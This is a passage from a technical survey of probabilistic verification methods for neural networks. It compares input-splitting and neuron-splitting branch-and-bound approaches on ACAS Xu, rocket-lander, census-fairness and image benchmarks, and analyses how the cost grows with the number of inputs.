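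They also adapt the standard branch-and-bound proof to argue that the method can reach any chosen undecided mass. However, that proof needs cuts along every input, which the impurity formula doesn't guarantee. Like BaBSB, regression trees may work well in practice, but PV's convergence proof doesn't cover them.

### Tests on ACAS Xu and a rocket lander

Li and colleagues tested the method on nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, using 1,000 samples for the first tree and 100 for each later one. They compared it with ProbStar, which follows sets of inputs through a ReLU network piece by piece. The table converts their results into bounds on the violation probability:

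| Network | Regression trees | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1,6 | 0.00% to 1.53% | 47 s | 0.28% to 6.63% | 316 s |
| N2,2 | 0.84% to 7.59% | 241 s | 1.96% to 10.75% | 430 s |
| N2,9 | 0.01% to 4.60% | 249 s | 0.03% to 12.04% | 747 s |
| N3,1 | 2.79% to 7.67% | 190 s | 3.05% to 8.61% | 274 s |
| N3,6 | 1.78% to 8.50% | 360 s | 2.08% to 12.03% | 577 s |
| N3,7 | 0.01% to 7.64% | 386 s | 0.23% to 8.84% | 465 s |
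| N4,1 | 0.00% to 3.83% | 155 s | 0.10% to 8.50% | 347 s |
| N4,7 | 2.07% to 8.66% | 382 s | 2.08% to 12.15% | 436 s |
| N5,3 | 0.00% to 2.66% | 81 s | 0.00% to 4.60% | 145 s |

The regression trees left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided, less than ProbStar on every network, and took less time. The time comparison favors the trees somewhat, because they ran on a graphics processor and ProbStar can run in parallel only on ordinary processors. Without parallel computing, the trees were still between 2 and 23 times as fast as ProbStar.

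The trees' advantage in tightness comes entirely from their upper bounds. ProbStar's lower bound is higher on eight of the nine networks and equal on the other. For N1,6, the trees found no violating regions, while ProbStar proved a violation probability of at least 0.28%. ProbStar is therefore the better choice here for showing that a network is unsafe. Since both sets of bounds are meant to be sound, a user could combine them and conclude that p for N1,6 is between 0.28% and 1.53%.

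A second test used nine networks with tanh activations that imitate the same ACAS Xu networks. ProbStar can't handle tanh, so the comparison was with plain branch and bound that always halves the longest edge. The regression trees finished all nine networks in 60 to 1,339 seconds, leaving 1.4% to 7.8% of the probability mass undecided. The plain method finished only two within the 30-minute limit, taking 17 and 21 times as long as the trees to reach nearly the same undecided mass. On the other seven it left 3.8% to 23.2% undecided. The plain method also found no violating regions in any network, whereas the trees proved a violation probability of at least 5.5% for the imitation of N3,7.

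The third test involved two networks that control a landing rocket, with nine inputs and two properties each. The trees left 8%, 23%, 27% and 65% of the probability mass undecided after 13 to 34 seconds. They did better than ProbStar, which left 36% to 83% undecided after 117 to 225 seconds. However, bounds that are 65 percentage points apart give little information about whether a controller is safe.

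### The stopping rule

These gaps are so wide partly because the experiments used a weaker stopping condition than the published algorithm. The published algorithm runs until the total probability of the undecided regions falls below a threshold ε. In the experiments, Li and colleagues stopped once no single undecided region had a probability above ε, but many small regions can still add up to a large total. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the 7.6% left undecided for N3,7 must consist of more than 7,600 regions.

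For the rocket lander, the threshold was 10⁻³. Ten cuts that each halve the probability, or about one cut per input, are enough to get below that. A lower threshold would have given tighter bounds and was feasible, since running times were about half a minute.

### How much of the gain comes from the trees

Plain branch and bound also ran on the original nine ACAS Xu networks and exceeded the two-hour limit on all of them. Li and colleagues don't report the bounds it had reached by then.

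Another of their experiments makes these timeouts look odd. They switched off the impurity formula in their own program, so that it always cut the longest edge, and compared the averages (using only uniform samples):

| Rule for choosing the input | ACAS Xu: undecided | ACAS Xu: time | Rocket lander: undecided | Rocket lander: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest edge throughout | 6.5% | 279 s | 91.9% | 30 s |
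| Impurity throughout | 6.1% | 349 s | 24.7% | 23 s |
| Longest edge first, impurity later | 3.4% | 212 s | 91.9% | 30 s |

On ACAS Xu, the program finished in under five minutes on average even with longest-edge cuts. The plain method needed more than two hours, so the difference must come from something other than the choice of which input to split, such as the position of the cuts or the way the two programs process regions. The impurity formula roughly halved the undecided mass and saved about a quarter of the time, but only when the program began with longest-edge cuts.

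On the rocket lander, the formula made a far larger difference, but only if the program used it from the start. The program seems to switch from longest-edge cuts to the formula once it has decided a set share of the probability, 75% in the last row. Longest-edge cuts decided only about 8%, so the program never switched, and the result was the same as without the formula. Since the best setting for one problem was useless for the other, a user with a new network would have to try several settings.

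Li and colleagues tried 250 combinations of settings on N1,6 and then reported results for that network along with the other eight. N1,6 has the smallest undecided mass and the shortest time in the table. Among the other eight, the undecided mass ranges from 2.7% to 7.6%. For the rocket lander, they tried 300 combinations on one of the two networks, and that network again had the better results. The reported running times don't include these searches. The tanh networks are better evidence that the settings carry over, because Li and colleagues used the ACAS Xu settings on them without further tuning.

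The plain method that Li and colleagues compared against is also weaker than PV as Boetius and colleagues ran it, because it uses the longest-edge rule. With that rule, PV solved only 8 of the 18 fairness problems. With BaBSB, PV bounded the violation rates of all 36 networks that ACAS Xu property 2 covers, leaving between 0.5% and 5.2% undecided after one minute per network without a graphics processor. Branch and bound with midpoint cuts can therefore produce useful bounds on these networks within a minute. These runs don't show that BaBSB beats regression trees, because they used uniform inputs and a different reading of the property. Li and colleagues didn't test both rules on the same networks with the same input distribution and time limit, which a direct comparison would require.

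## How the cost grows with the number of inputs

Good rules for choosing splits tighten the bounds faster, but the number of inputs usually has a larger effect on the amount of computation needed. A few hundred boxes can give useful bounds for a network with two inputs, but the same precision with ten inputs can require too many boxes to process in practice.

### Counting the boxes on the boundary

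Suppose that n inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and that a program divides the input space into boxes with sides of length h. If its bounds on f are tight, the only undecided boxes are those that the boundary passes through, where f changes sign. With two inputs the boundary is a curve, so halving h doubles the number of boxes along it. With three inputs it is a surface, and halving h quadruples the number. In general, halving h multiplies the number by 2^(n-1), so

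undecided boxes ≈ c / h^(n-1)

where the constant c depends on the size and direction of the boundary. Each box has probability h^n, so the undecided mass is

U ≈ c·h

To bring U down to a target e, the program needs boxes with side h = e/c. Their number is then

undecided boxes ≈ c^n / e^(n-1)

The grids for the small example, f(x) = 0.4 - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1), fit this well. With box sides h of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, they left 5, 9, 19 and 39 boxes undecided. Multiplying each count by h gives 1.25, 1.13, 1.19 and 1.22. The exact limit is 1.2, because the boundary from (0.4, 1) to (1, 0.4) crosses about 0.6/h vertical grid lines and as many horizontal ones, entering a new box each time. Reaching U = 0.01 therefore takes about 1.2² / 0.01 = 144 undecided boxes.

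With c = 1, the formula gives these numbers:

| Inputs | Boxes for U = 0.1 | Boxes for U = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |

A program that bounded a million boxes per second would need less than two minutes for 10⁸ boxes, but more than 30,000 years for 10¹⁸. For an image with 784 pixels, cutting each pixel's range in two would produce 2^784 boxes.

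The constant c can also grow with the number of inputs. It is the total size of the boundary's n shadows, one along each input direction. In the small example, both shadows have length 0.6. If f had five inputs and changed sign where their sum is 2.5, each shadow would have size 0.6 and c would be about 3. The formula raises c to the fifth power, so reaching U = 0.01 would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ boxes, compared with 10⁸ if c were 1.

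Bounding the larger boxes along the way multiplies the work only by a small factor, about 5 in the small example.

A uniform grid has 1/h^n boxes. With five inputs, c = 1 and U = 0.01, that is 10¹⁰ boxes, a hundred times as many as lie on the boundary. Li and colleagues blame uniform partitioning for the exponential number of subdivisions in earlier methods, but cutting only the undecided boxes just lowers the exponent from n to n - 1, so the growth is still exponential.

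### What tighter bounds and better cuts can save

Loose bounds also leave undecided some boxes that are near the boundary but don't touch it. If this makes the undecided band twice as thick, c doubles. The program then needs boxes half as wide to reach the same U, and the number of boxes grows by a factor of 2^n, which is 4 for two inputs, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. With five inputs, a bounding method that halves c is therefore worth using even if it takes 20 times as long per box.

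Tighter bounds don't change the exponent on e, so reducing U from 1% to 0.1% still multiplies the number of boxes by 10^(n-1), which is 10,000 for five inputs. With nine inputs, as in the rocket lander tests, halving U takes 256 times as many boxes.

Better-placed cuts have a similar effect. In the small example, covering the boundary with a total area of 0.01 takes 144 boxes on a regular grid, but would take 36 squares if their diagonals lay along the boundary. Halving c gives the same saving.

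For a boundary where the sum of the inputs is constant, a short argument shows how much the best possible cuts could achieve. Suppose one box covers a piece of the boundary whose shadow has size A in every direction. Each face of the box must then have size at least A, so the volume of the box is at least A^(n/(n-1)). The total volume of a given number of boxes is smallest when all of them cover equally large pieces. If the whole boundary has a shadow of size s in each direction, this gives

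undecided boxes ≥ s^n / e^(n-1)

In the small example, s is 0.6 and the limit for U = 0.01 is exactly 36. For the boundary with five inputs, the limit is about 7.7 million boxes, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁰ for a regular grid. Methods such as Li and colleagues' regression trees could therefore use far fewer boxes than a regular grid, but the exponent on e is the same as before.

### Why optimization can avoid this growth

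Branch and bound is also a standard way to minimize a function, and better bounds can remove most of the growth in cost for that problem. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) describes a "cluster effect", in which a program splits repeatedly near the solution before it converges. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the bounds tighten as boxes shrink. Bounds have convergence order 1 if their error shrinks in proportion to the box's width, and order 2 if it shrinks with the square of the width.

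According to *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020), with order 1, the work needed to find the minimum to within e generally grows as a power of 1/e. With order 2, it grows only with the logarithm of 1/e, although the constant factor can be very large. This is because a smooth function is almost flat near its minimum, and at a distance d its value is typically higher by an amount proportional to d². With order 1, the error is proportional to h, so the program can't rule out boxes within about √h of the minimum, and the number of these boxes grows as h shrinks. With order 2, the error is proportional to h², so only boxes within about h remain, and their number stays roughly constant.

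When bounding a violation probability, the difficult boxes lie around an entire boundary rather than a single point. A higher convergence order removes only the extra boxes on either side of the boundary.

The exponent can fall if the method decides part of a box. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, use linear bounds to find a polytope inside each region where the property provably holds. If the boundary is smooth and the linear bounds follow it closely, the undecided sliver in each box has a thickness proportional to h² instead of h. With all constants equal to 1, the number of boxes is then about

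1 / e^((n-1)/2)

For U = 0.01, this reduces the number of boxes from 10⁸ to 10⁴ with five inputs, and from 10¹⁸ to 10⁹ with ten. The number still grows exponentially, though more slowly, and each region now requires computing the volume of a polytope. Zhang and colleagues note that computing this volume exactly takes a lot of computation, and they estimate it from random samples when they optimize the bounds.

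### When fewer boxes are enough

The formula assumes that the inputs are continuous and uniformly distributed and that the boundary is slanted with respect to all of them. Many practical problems are easier than this.

If f doesn't depend on an input, the program never needs to cut it, and n should count only the remaining inputs. An input with a weak effect needs only a few cuts. BaBSB can usually avoid the unnecessary cuts, but the longest-edge rule can't.

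A boundary parallel to an axis takes few cuts to resolve. Suppose f changes sign at x1 = 0.3, whatever the other inputs are. Each midpoint cut along x1 then halves the undecided mass, so seven cuts bring it below 0.01 for any number of inputs. A rule that finds the boundary's position could finish with one cut.

U depends on the input distribution because it is a probability, not a volume. If both inputs in the small example were Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, little probability would lie near the boundary. U would be about 0.1·h instead of 1.2·h, so reaching U = 0.001 would take about 120 boxes instead of 1,440.

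The input distribution can also make a problem harder. PV solved one of the fairness problems in 56 seconds, but could not solve it within 15 minutes after Boetius and colleagues clipped the problem's distribution to realistic values. They suspect that the network has a complicated boundary in a part of the input space that clipping made much more probable.

Rare violations don't necessarily require more boxes, provided that they lie close together. Suppose the violating triangle in the small example had short sides of length t instead of 0.6. Then p would be t²/2 and c would be 2t. Bringing U down to a tenth of p would take

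(2t)² / (t²/20) = 80

undecided boxes, however small t is. The program would need only a few more cuts to reach a smaller triangle. If the violations were scattered over many small clusters, it would need about 80 boxes for each one.

With discrete inputs, the number of possible combinations limits the work, but this number itself grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### A check against ACAS Xu

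The ACAS Xu networks have five continuous inputs, so the formula makes the number of boxes proportional to 1/U⁴. If the time per box is constant, running PV six times as long should shrink the gap between its bounds by a factor of 6^(1/4), or about 1.6. Boetius and colleagues recorded the gap after ten minutes and after an hour for property 2 and for two harder properties:

| Property and network | Gap after 10 minutes | Gap after 1 hour | Reduction factor |
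|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2, N4,3 | 0.97% | 0.62% | 1.6 |
| Property 2, N4,9 | 0.48% | 0.21% | 2.3 |
| Property 2, N5,8 | 0.76% | 0.59% | 1.3 |
| Property 7, N1,9 | 51.66% | 30.45% | 1.7 |
| Property 8, N2,9 | 34.30% | 15.23% | 2.3 |

The factors lie on both sides of 1.6, so the formula gives roughly the right rate of progress. A gap can shrink faster than the formula implies when many boxes are undecided only because their bounds are loose. This may well be true of properties 7 and 8, where PV had found no violating region after an hour.

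If N4,3 kept following the formula, reducing its gap from 0.62% to 0.062% would take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. A computer 100 times as fast would do it in about four days, but in one hour it would reduce the gap only to about 0.2%.

### What the hardness result rules out

The box-counting argument applies only to methods that divide the input space into boxes, so another kind of method might avoid the growth. But Marzari and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-complete, which suggests that no exact method can avoid the growth in every case.

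Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula has n variables that are each true or false, and m clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3". It is true if every clause is true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x3" becomes 1 - x3. For each clause, a neuron computes

y = 1 - ReLU(1 - (sum of the clause's three terms))

This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the clause above, y = 1 - ReLU(x3 - x1 - x2), which is 0 only when x1 and x2 are false and x3 is true. To make a violation correspond to a negative output, let

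f(x) = m - 0.5 - (y1 + y2 + ... + ym)

If all m clauses are true, f(x) is -0.5. If at least one is false, f(x) is 0.5 or more. The violating inputs are therefore exactly the assignments that make the formula true. If every input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, then

p = (number of assignments that make the formula true) / 2^n

If an algorithm could compute p exactly for every network in time polynomial in the network's size, then P would equal NP, which most researchers believe is false.

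Even deciding whether p is positive is NP-complete, and p can be tiny. A formula with 30 variables may be true for just one assignment, which makes p about one in a billion.

The theorem doesn't rule out an efficient way to bound p to within a fixed margin, such as 0.01. Random sampling can already estimate p to within that margin using a number of samples that doesn't depend on n, but only with some stated confidence.

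The theorem also does not directly apply to networks with a small, fixed number of inputs, because the construction needs a new input for every variable in the logical formula it encodes. It concerns the worst case, where the weights are carefully chosen to encode a difficult formula. A network trained to steer an aircraft may have a much simpler boundary.

### Exact counting in 2023

Marzari and colleagues also measured how quickly exact counting becomes infeasible. They ran their exact algorithm, with a 24-hour limit, on small random networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and inputs between 0 and 1.

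| Network inputs | Networks tested | Time for an exact count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 196 to 234 minutes |
| 5 | 3 | More than 24 hours |
| 10 | 1 | More than 24 hours |

It also exceeded the limit on all 34 ACAS Xu networks that they tested on property 2.

The time needed for exact counting grows especially fast with the number of inputs, because the program has to keep cutting along the boundary until it reaches single grid points. Marzari and colleagues rounded the inputs to three decimal places in their main experiments. At that precision, the boundary passes through about 1,000·c grid cells with two inputs and about 10¹²·c with five. If c and the time per cell stayed the same, a count that took three hours with two inputs would take three billion hours with five.

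These times are not a limit for exact counting in general, since ProVe_SLR later finished individual ACAS Xu networks within 5 to 12 hours.

### Adding inputs one at a time

Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark called MiniACSIncome to find PV's limits. It uses US census data on about 100,000 people, and the networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The smallest version uses only a person's sex. The others add class of work, education, weekly working hours, marital status, race, household relationship and age, in that order. For each version, they trained a network with ten hidden neurons and used PV to check whether the network met demographic parity between the sexes.

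| Variables | Network inputs | Possible combinations | PV's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 s |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 41 s |
| 3 | 34 | 382 | 121 s |
| 4 | 35 | 38,000 | 219 s |
| 5 | 40 | 190,000 | 367 s |
| 6 | 49 | 1.7 million | 675 s |
| 7 | 67 | 31 million | 1,314 s |
| 8 | 68 | 2.4 billion | More than 1 hour |

These problems are easier than their number of network inputs suggests, because many of the inputs encode categories of the same variable. The version with 67 inputs has 31 million possible combinations, far fewer than the 2^67 that 67 independent binary inputs would have.

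All the variables are discrete, so running the network on every combination also gives the exact answer. This was faster than PV with up to three variables, when all the combinations fitted into one batch. PV was faster on the larger versions because it can decide many combinations at once with a single bound. Between four and seven variables, the number of combinations grew about 800-fold, while PV's running time grew only sixfold.

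This growth is much slower than the formula for continuous inputs gives, partly because PV had an easier task. It could stop as soon as it established whether the fairness ratio was above or below the threshold, without having to reach a fixed gap. All seven networks for which it reached an answer were unfair, some by a wide margin. On the test data, the networks for one and two variables never predicted a high income for a woman.

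PV's time roughly doubled with each of the last three variables it could handle. Another doubling would have taken it to about 44 minutes, so the eight-variable version was harder than this trend suggests. Age, the added variable, multiplied the number of combinations by almost 80. The ratio may also have been closer to the threshold, but there is no way to tell without a result for this network.

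### The effect of network size

Boetius and colleagues also varied the network's size while keeping the same four variables. They tested networks with a single layer of up to 10,000 neurons and networks with up to ten layers of ten neurons, and PV's running time barely changed.

Boetius and colleagues had not expected this, because a larger network can have a more complicated boundary, which increases c. But it doesn't have to, and on this dataset a more complicated boundary would not have made the larger networks more accurate. Almost all of them classified 75% of the test data correctly, the same as the network with ten neurons. The researchers conclude that a proper test needs data on which larger networks perform better.

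The small input space also limits what we can conclude from this experiment. There are only 38,000 possible input combinations, so PV never has to separate more than 38,000 points, however intricate the boundary is. Continuous inputs have no such limit, so a larger network could require many more regions. The bounds for a larger network may also be looser and take longer to compute.

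## Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

Boxes fit a slanted boundary badly, and the fit gets worse with every additional input dimension. A ReLU network can instead be split where the input of a neuron changes sign. The network's function f changes slope only at such places, so it is simpler on each of the resulting pieces.

One split on the sign of x1 + x2 - 1 solves the small example, f(x) = 0.4 - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1). f(x) is 0.4 where the sign is negative and 1.4 - x1 - x2 where it is positive, so p is exactly 0.18. The bounds from a grid of boxes approach this value but never reach it. One split would still be enough if the neuron received the sum of any number of inputs, while with ten inputs a grid could need 10¹⁸ boxes or more to bring the undecided mass down to 0.01.

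### Polytopes in place of boxes

Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so the network is a linear function. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a ReLU network as a collection of such linear functions, each valid on its own convex polytope. Checking a property on one polytope is easy, but there are two difficulties.

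The first is the number of polytopes. With k unstable neurons there are 2^k combinations of signs, though some may be impossible. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, z1 is never smaller than z2, so z1 can't be negative while z2 is positive, and only three of the four combinations occur. Having few inputs also limits the number. With n inputs, k neurons in the first layer create at most

1 + k + C(k, 2) + ... + C(k, n)

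pieces, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of k. For two inputs and ten neurons this is 56, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and 50 neurons in the first layer, it is about 2.4 million, and five more layers can divide these pieces further. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2^k combinations can occur.

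The second difficulty is computing the probability of a polytope. For a box with independent inputs, this is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. For a polytope, it is the probability that several linear functions of the inputs are all at most 0. If the inputs are Gaussian, these functions are correlated Gaussian variables. The probability for one function has a simple formula, but the joint probability for many generally has no closed formula and requires numerical integration or random sampling. If the inputs are uniform, the probability is a volume, and computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard in general.

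### Enumerating the linear pieces

Some methods work through the linear pieces one by one. Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, describe a program that does this with sets called ProbStars (short for "probabilistic stars"). As Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines it, a ProbStar consists of a center c, a matrix V, a list α of Gaussian random numbers, and linear limits on α. It contains the points

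x = c + V·α, where C·α ≤ d

and its probability is P(C·α ≤ d).

The program starts with a ProbStar for the inputs and moves it through the network. A linear layer changes only c and V. At an unstable neuron, the program makes two copies of the set. In one, it adds the condition that the neuron's input is at least 0 and leaves the value unchanged. In the other, it adds the opposite condition and sets the value to 0. Every value remains a linear function of α, so the program doesn't need to approximate the network. At the network's output, it adds the condition for a violation to each set and sums the resulting probabilities.

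For the small example, the program ends up with two sets, one for each sign of x1 + x2 - 1. Only inputs in the set where x1 + x2 - 1 is at least 0 can violate the property, so the program adds the condition x1 + x2 > 1.4 to that set and computes the probability of the resulting set.

The exact version of this method follows every possible combination of signs. An approximate version drops sets whose probability is below a chosen threshold, and the dropped probability must count as undecided. This probably explains why ProbStar proved more violations on ACAS Xu than regression trees did but left more of the probability undecided. Tran and colleagues note that the filtering can itself require a lot of computation.

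SpaceScanner, the program in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, finds the pieces by running the network on actual inputs. It therefore never examines an impossible combination of signs, and any piece it hasn't reached remains undecided.

Both methods only work if the network is linear on each piece, so ProbStar couldn't handle the tanh networks that Li and colleagues tested.

### Fixing only some of the signs

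BaB-prob, the method by Wang and Tsiotras, avoids a full enumeration by fixing the signs of some neurons and enclosing the other ReLUs between lines. Each set of fixed signs defines a branch, such as all inputs for which one first-layer neuron receives a negative number and one second-layer neuron receives a positive number.

The method starts with a single branch that has no fixed signs, where its bounds are the same half-space probabilities that PROVEN uses. It then repeats these steps:

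1. Add up the lower bounds of all branches, and likewise the upper bounds. Stop if they settle the question.
2. Take the branch with the largest gap between its bounds.
3. Choose an unstable neuron and create two new branches, one for each sign.
4. Recompute the linear bounds in each branch, with an exact line for the chosen ReLU.
5. Compute new probability bounds for both branches.

The last step has a complication. In the first layer, a neuron's input z is a linear function of x, so a fixed sign cuts the input space along a flat boundary. In deeper layers z is usually not linear, so BaB-prob encloses it between two linear functions, low_z and high_z. For a branch where z is at least 0, the violation probability then satisfies

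P(high(X) < 0 and low_z(X) ≥ 0) ≤ P(f(X) < 0 and z(X) ≥ 0) ≤ P(low(X) < 0 and high_z(X) ≥ 0)

where low and high enclose f as before. The lower bound counts only inputs that certainly belong to the branch and certainly violate the property. The upper bound counts every input that might do both. For a branch where z is negative, the conditions on z become high_z(X) < 0 on the left and low_z(X) < 0 on the right. Every further fixed sign adds a condition to both sides, so each bound is the probability of a polytope.

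The linear bounds on f are valid only where the fixed signs are correct, so the proof has to show that the lower bound never relies on them elsewhere. The conditions on first-layer neurons are exact, so an input that meets them has the required signs in that layer. The linear bounds on the second layer are therefore valid for this input, and meeting the second-layer conditions guarantees the correct signs there too. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to f. A similar argument shows that the upper bound misses no violation.

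The example with two ReLUs shows how much a single split can help:

z1 = x1 + x2 - 0.5
z2 = x1 + 0.5·x2 - 0.5
g(x) = ReLU(z1) - ReLU(z2)

Without a split, CROWN's lines give an upper bound of 0.5 on the violation probability. BaB-prob could split on z2. Where z2 is at least 0, g(x) is at least z1 - z2 = 0.5·x2, so there are no violations. Where z2 is negative, CROWN's original slope gives g(x) ≥ z1, which can be negative only where x1 + x2 is below 0.5. This region is a triangle with an area of 0.125, so the upper bound drops to 0.125. Splitting the negative-z2 branch on z1 lowers the bound to 0, the true violation probability.

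### Choosing which neuron to split

Splitting on a deep neuron too early can add uncertainty. If low_z(x) is negative and high_z(x) is not, the linear bounds don't show which branch x belongs to. Such an input may count toward the upper bounds of both branches, but it can't count toward either lower bound. Wang and Tsiotras therefore define the uncertainty level of a neuron as

q = P(low_z(X) < 0 ≤ high_z(X))

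Suppose a second-layer neuron receives

w = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) - 0.2

with both inputs uniform on the unit square. CROWN's lines place w between -0.2 and 0.5·(x1 + x2) - 0.2. The lower bound is always negative, and the upper bound is at least 0 wherever x1 + x2 is at least 0.4, so q is 0.92. Splitting the first-layer neuron removes this uncertainty. In one branch w is exactly -0.2, in the other it is exactly x1 + x2 - 1.2, and q is 0 in both.

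The first of BaB-prob's two rules splits unstable neurons layer by layer. It moves to the next layer only when the current one has no unstable neurons left, so the neuron it chooses always has an uncertainty level of 0.

However, a neuron with a low uncertainty level may have little effect on f. This is a particular problem in convolutional networks, where one layer can have tens of thousands of neurons. The second rule therefore uses BaBSR, a score from yes-or-no verification that estimates how much splitting a neuron would raise the lower bound on f. The program splits the highest-scoring neuron whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01.

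In Wang and Tsiotras's tests, the layer-by-layer rule generally needed fewer splits on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, the score-based rule needed fewer, sometimes by a factor of about 100.

### Why the method finishes

Each split removes at least one unstable neuron from a branch, and the network has finitely many neurons, so repeated splitting eventually leaves every branch with no unstable neurons. A line then represents each ReLU in a branch exactly. As a result, low and high both equal f, the bounds on the split neurons are exact, and the branch's lower and upper probability bounds are equal. Summing these bounds over all branches gives exactly p. BaB-prob is therefore complete for ReLU networks, although k unstable neurons may require up to 2^k branches.

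Unlike PV's, this guarantee covers exact ties, such as a required probability of 0.82 in the small example, and networks where f equals 0 on a set of positive probability.

Wang and Tsiotras note that the proof extends to other piecewise-linear activation functions. It doesn't cover tanh, which is still curved after the sign of its input is fixed. The proof assumes that the program can compute the probability of every polytope exactly.

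### Sampled probabilities in the experiments

In their experiments with BaB-prob, Wang and Tsiotras estimated each of these probabilities from 100,000 random samples because they found that computing them exactly could take too long with many inputs. The answers are therefore statistical, even though the underlying method is sound.

They calculate the confidence in an answer with Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of random numbers is likely to stray from its expected value:

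confidence ≥ 1 - exp(-N·ε² / (2·v + 2·ε/3))

Here N is the number of samples per probability, and ε is the margin by which the estimated total exceeds the required probability. v is the sum of b·(1 - b) over all branches, where b is the bound for one branch. The true values of b are unknown, so the program uses its estimates instead.

If the required probability is 0.95, 99.99% confidence takes a margin of about 0.003 with one branch. If the same probability is spread over a great many small branches, v is larger and the margin must be about 0.013. Splitting tightens the true bounds but can make the estimate of their sum less precise.

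More than 99.5% of the answers had a confidence above 99.99%. If an answer fell short, the program continued until the confidence reached that level or time ran out, and the researchers counted the answer as a success either way.

Running the network on 100,000 random inputs would give the same kind of guarantee without any splitting. The experiments are useful mainly as evidence that neuron splitting can make the bounds tight enough with a manageable number of branches. They don't show how long it would take to compute a sound answer, which would require sound bounds on each polytope's probability.

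### BaB-prob against PV and PROVEN

Wang and Tsiotras tested whether networks keep their classification when Gaussian noise is added to an input. For each of 22 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they chose 30 correctly classified images and one rival class per image. The correct class had to score higher than the rival with probability at least 0.95. The noise was independent for each pixel, and 99.7% of it lay within a ball of radius 0.02 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. Each method had 120 seconds per problem on a computer with an RTX 4090 GPU.

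The table gives the percentage of problems solved for some of these networks:

| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, by layer | BaB-prob, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 256 neurons | 17% | 17% | 97% | 63% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
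| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 50% | 43% | 100% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |

PV didn't solve more problems than PROVEN on any of the 22 networks, although PROVEN doesn't split. PV counts a region only if its worst-case bounds decide the whole region, and halving the range of one pixel out of 784 barely changes those bounds. PROVEN benefits because independent noise in many pixels partly cancels out. BaB-prob keeps this benefit and tightens the linear bounds. The noise was small, which probably made neuron splitting easier by leaving many neurons stable.

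The second set of tests used networks from VNN-COMP 2025, again with Gaussian noise and a required probability of 0.95:

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, by layer | BaB-prob, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 81.7% |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| safenlp (language) | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
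| collins_rul | 400–800 | 91.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| relusplitter, MNIST | 784 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 96.2% |
| cora | 784–3,072 | 19.4% | 17.2% | 58.9% | 34.4% |
| relusplitter, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 76.7% | 46.7% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 52.0% | 57.0% |

Input splitting was clearly better on ACAS Xu, where PV averaged 15 seconds per problem and BaB-prob averaged more than a minute. On linearizenn, PV averaged less than a tenth of a second, while the faster version of BaB-prob averaged 21 seconds. With 30 inputs, neuron splitting was already much better.

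The control tasks are an exception to this pattern. They have only two to five inputs, yet BaB-prob solved all of them and took 9 seconds on average with the layer-by-layer rule, compared with 20 seconds for PV. The number of inputs alone therefore doesn't predict which method will do better. The number of unstable neurons also matters, and it depends on the network and the range of the inputs.

The settings may have put PV at a disadvantage. Wang and Tsiotras ran it on only four regions at a time for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and four or eight for the competition networks, although PV is designed for large batches. Larger batches might have let it solve more of the problems that have few inputs. They would probably help much less with 784 inputs, because cutting every region once more doubles the number of regions.

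### Unions of polytopes with either kind of split

PREMAP, the program by Zhang and colleagues, can split on inputs or on neurons, but not on both in the same run. The polytopes where its linear lower bounds prove the property, one from each region, together form an inner approximation of the safe inputs. Linear upper bounds give an outer approximation that contains every safe input. With uniform inputs,

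1 - (outer share) ≤ p ≤ 1 - (inner share)

where each share is the approximation's volume divided by that of the whole input space.

PREMAP next splits the region where, based on random samples, the polytope's volume seems to differ most from that of the true safe set. To choose an input, it tries a cut along each one and compares the resulting volumes. Early in a run, the inner polytopes are often empty whichever input it cuts, so PREMAP uses a smoothed score that also favors cuts that bring sampled points closer to a polytope. The smoothed score halved the average running time for inner approximations on three control tasks. When splitting on a neuron, PREMAP chooses the one whose sign divides the region most evenly.

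The approximations can be much faster to compute than an exact enumeration. On a parking task with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, an exact method took an average of 53 minutes to describe the inputs leading to one decision with 13 polytopes. PREMAP covered 94.5% of those inputs with four polytopes in about a second.

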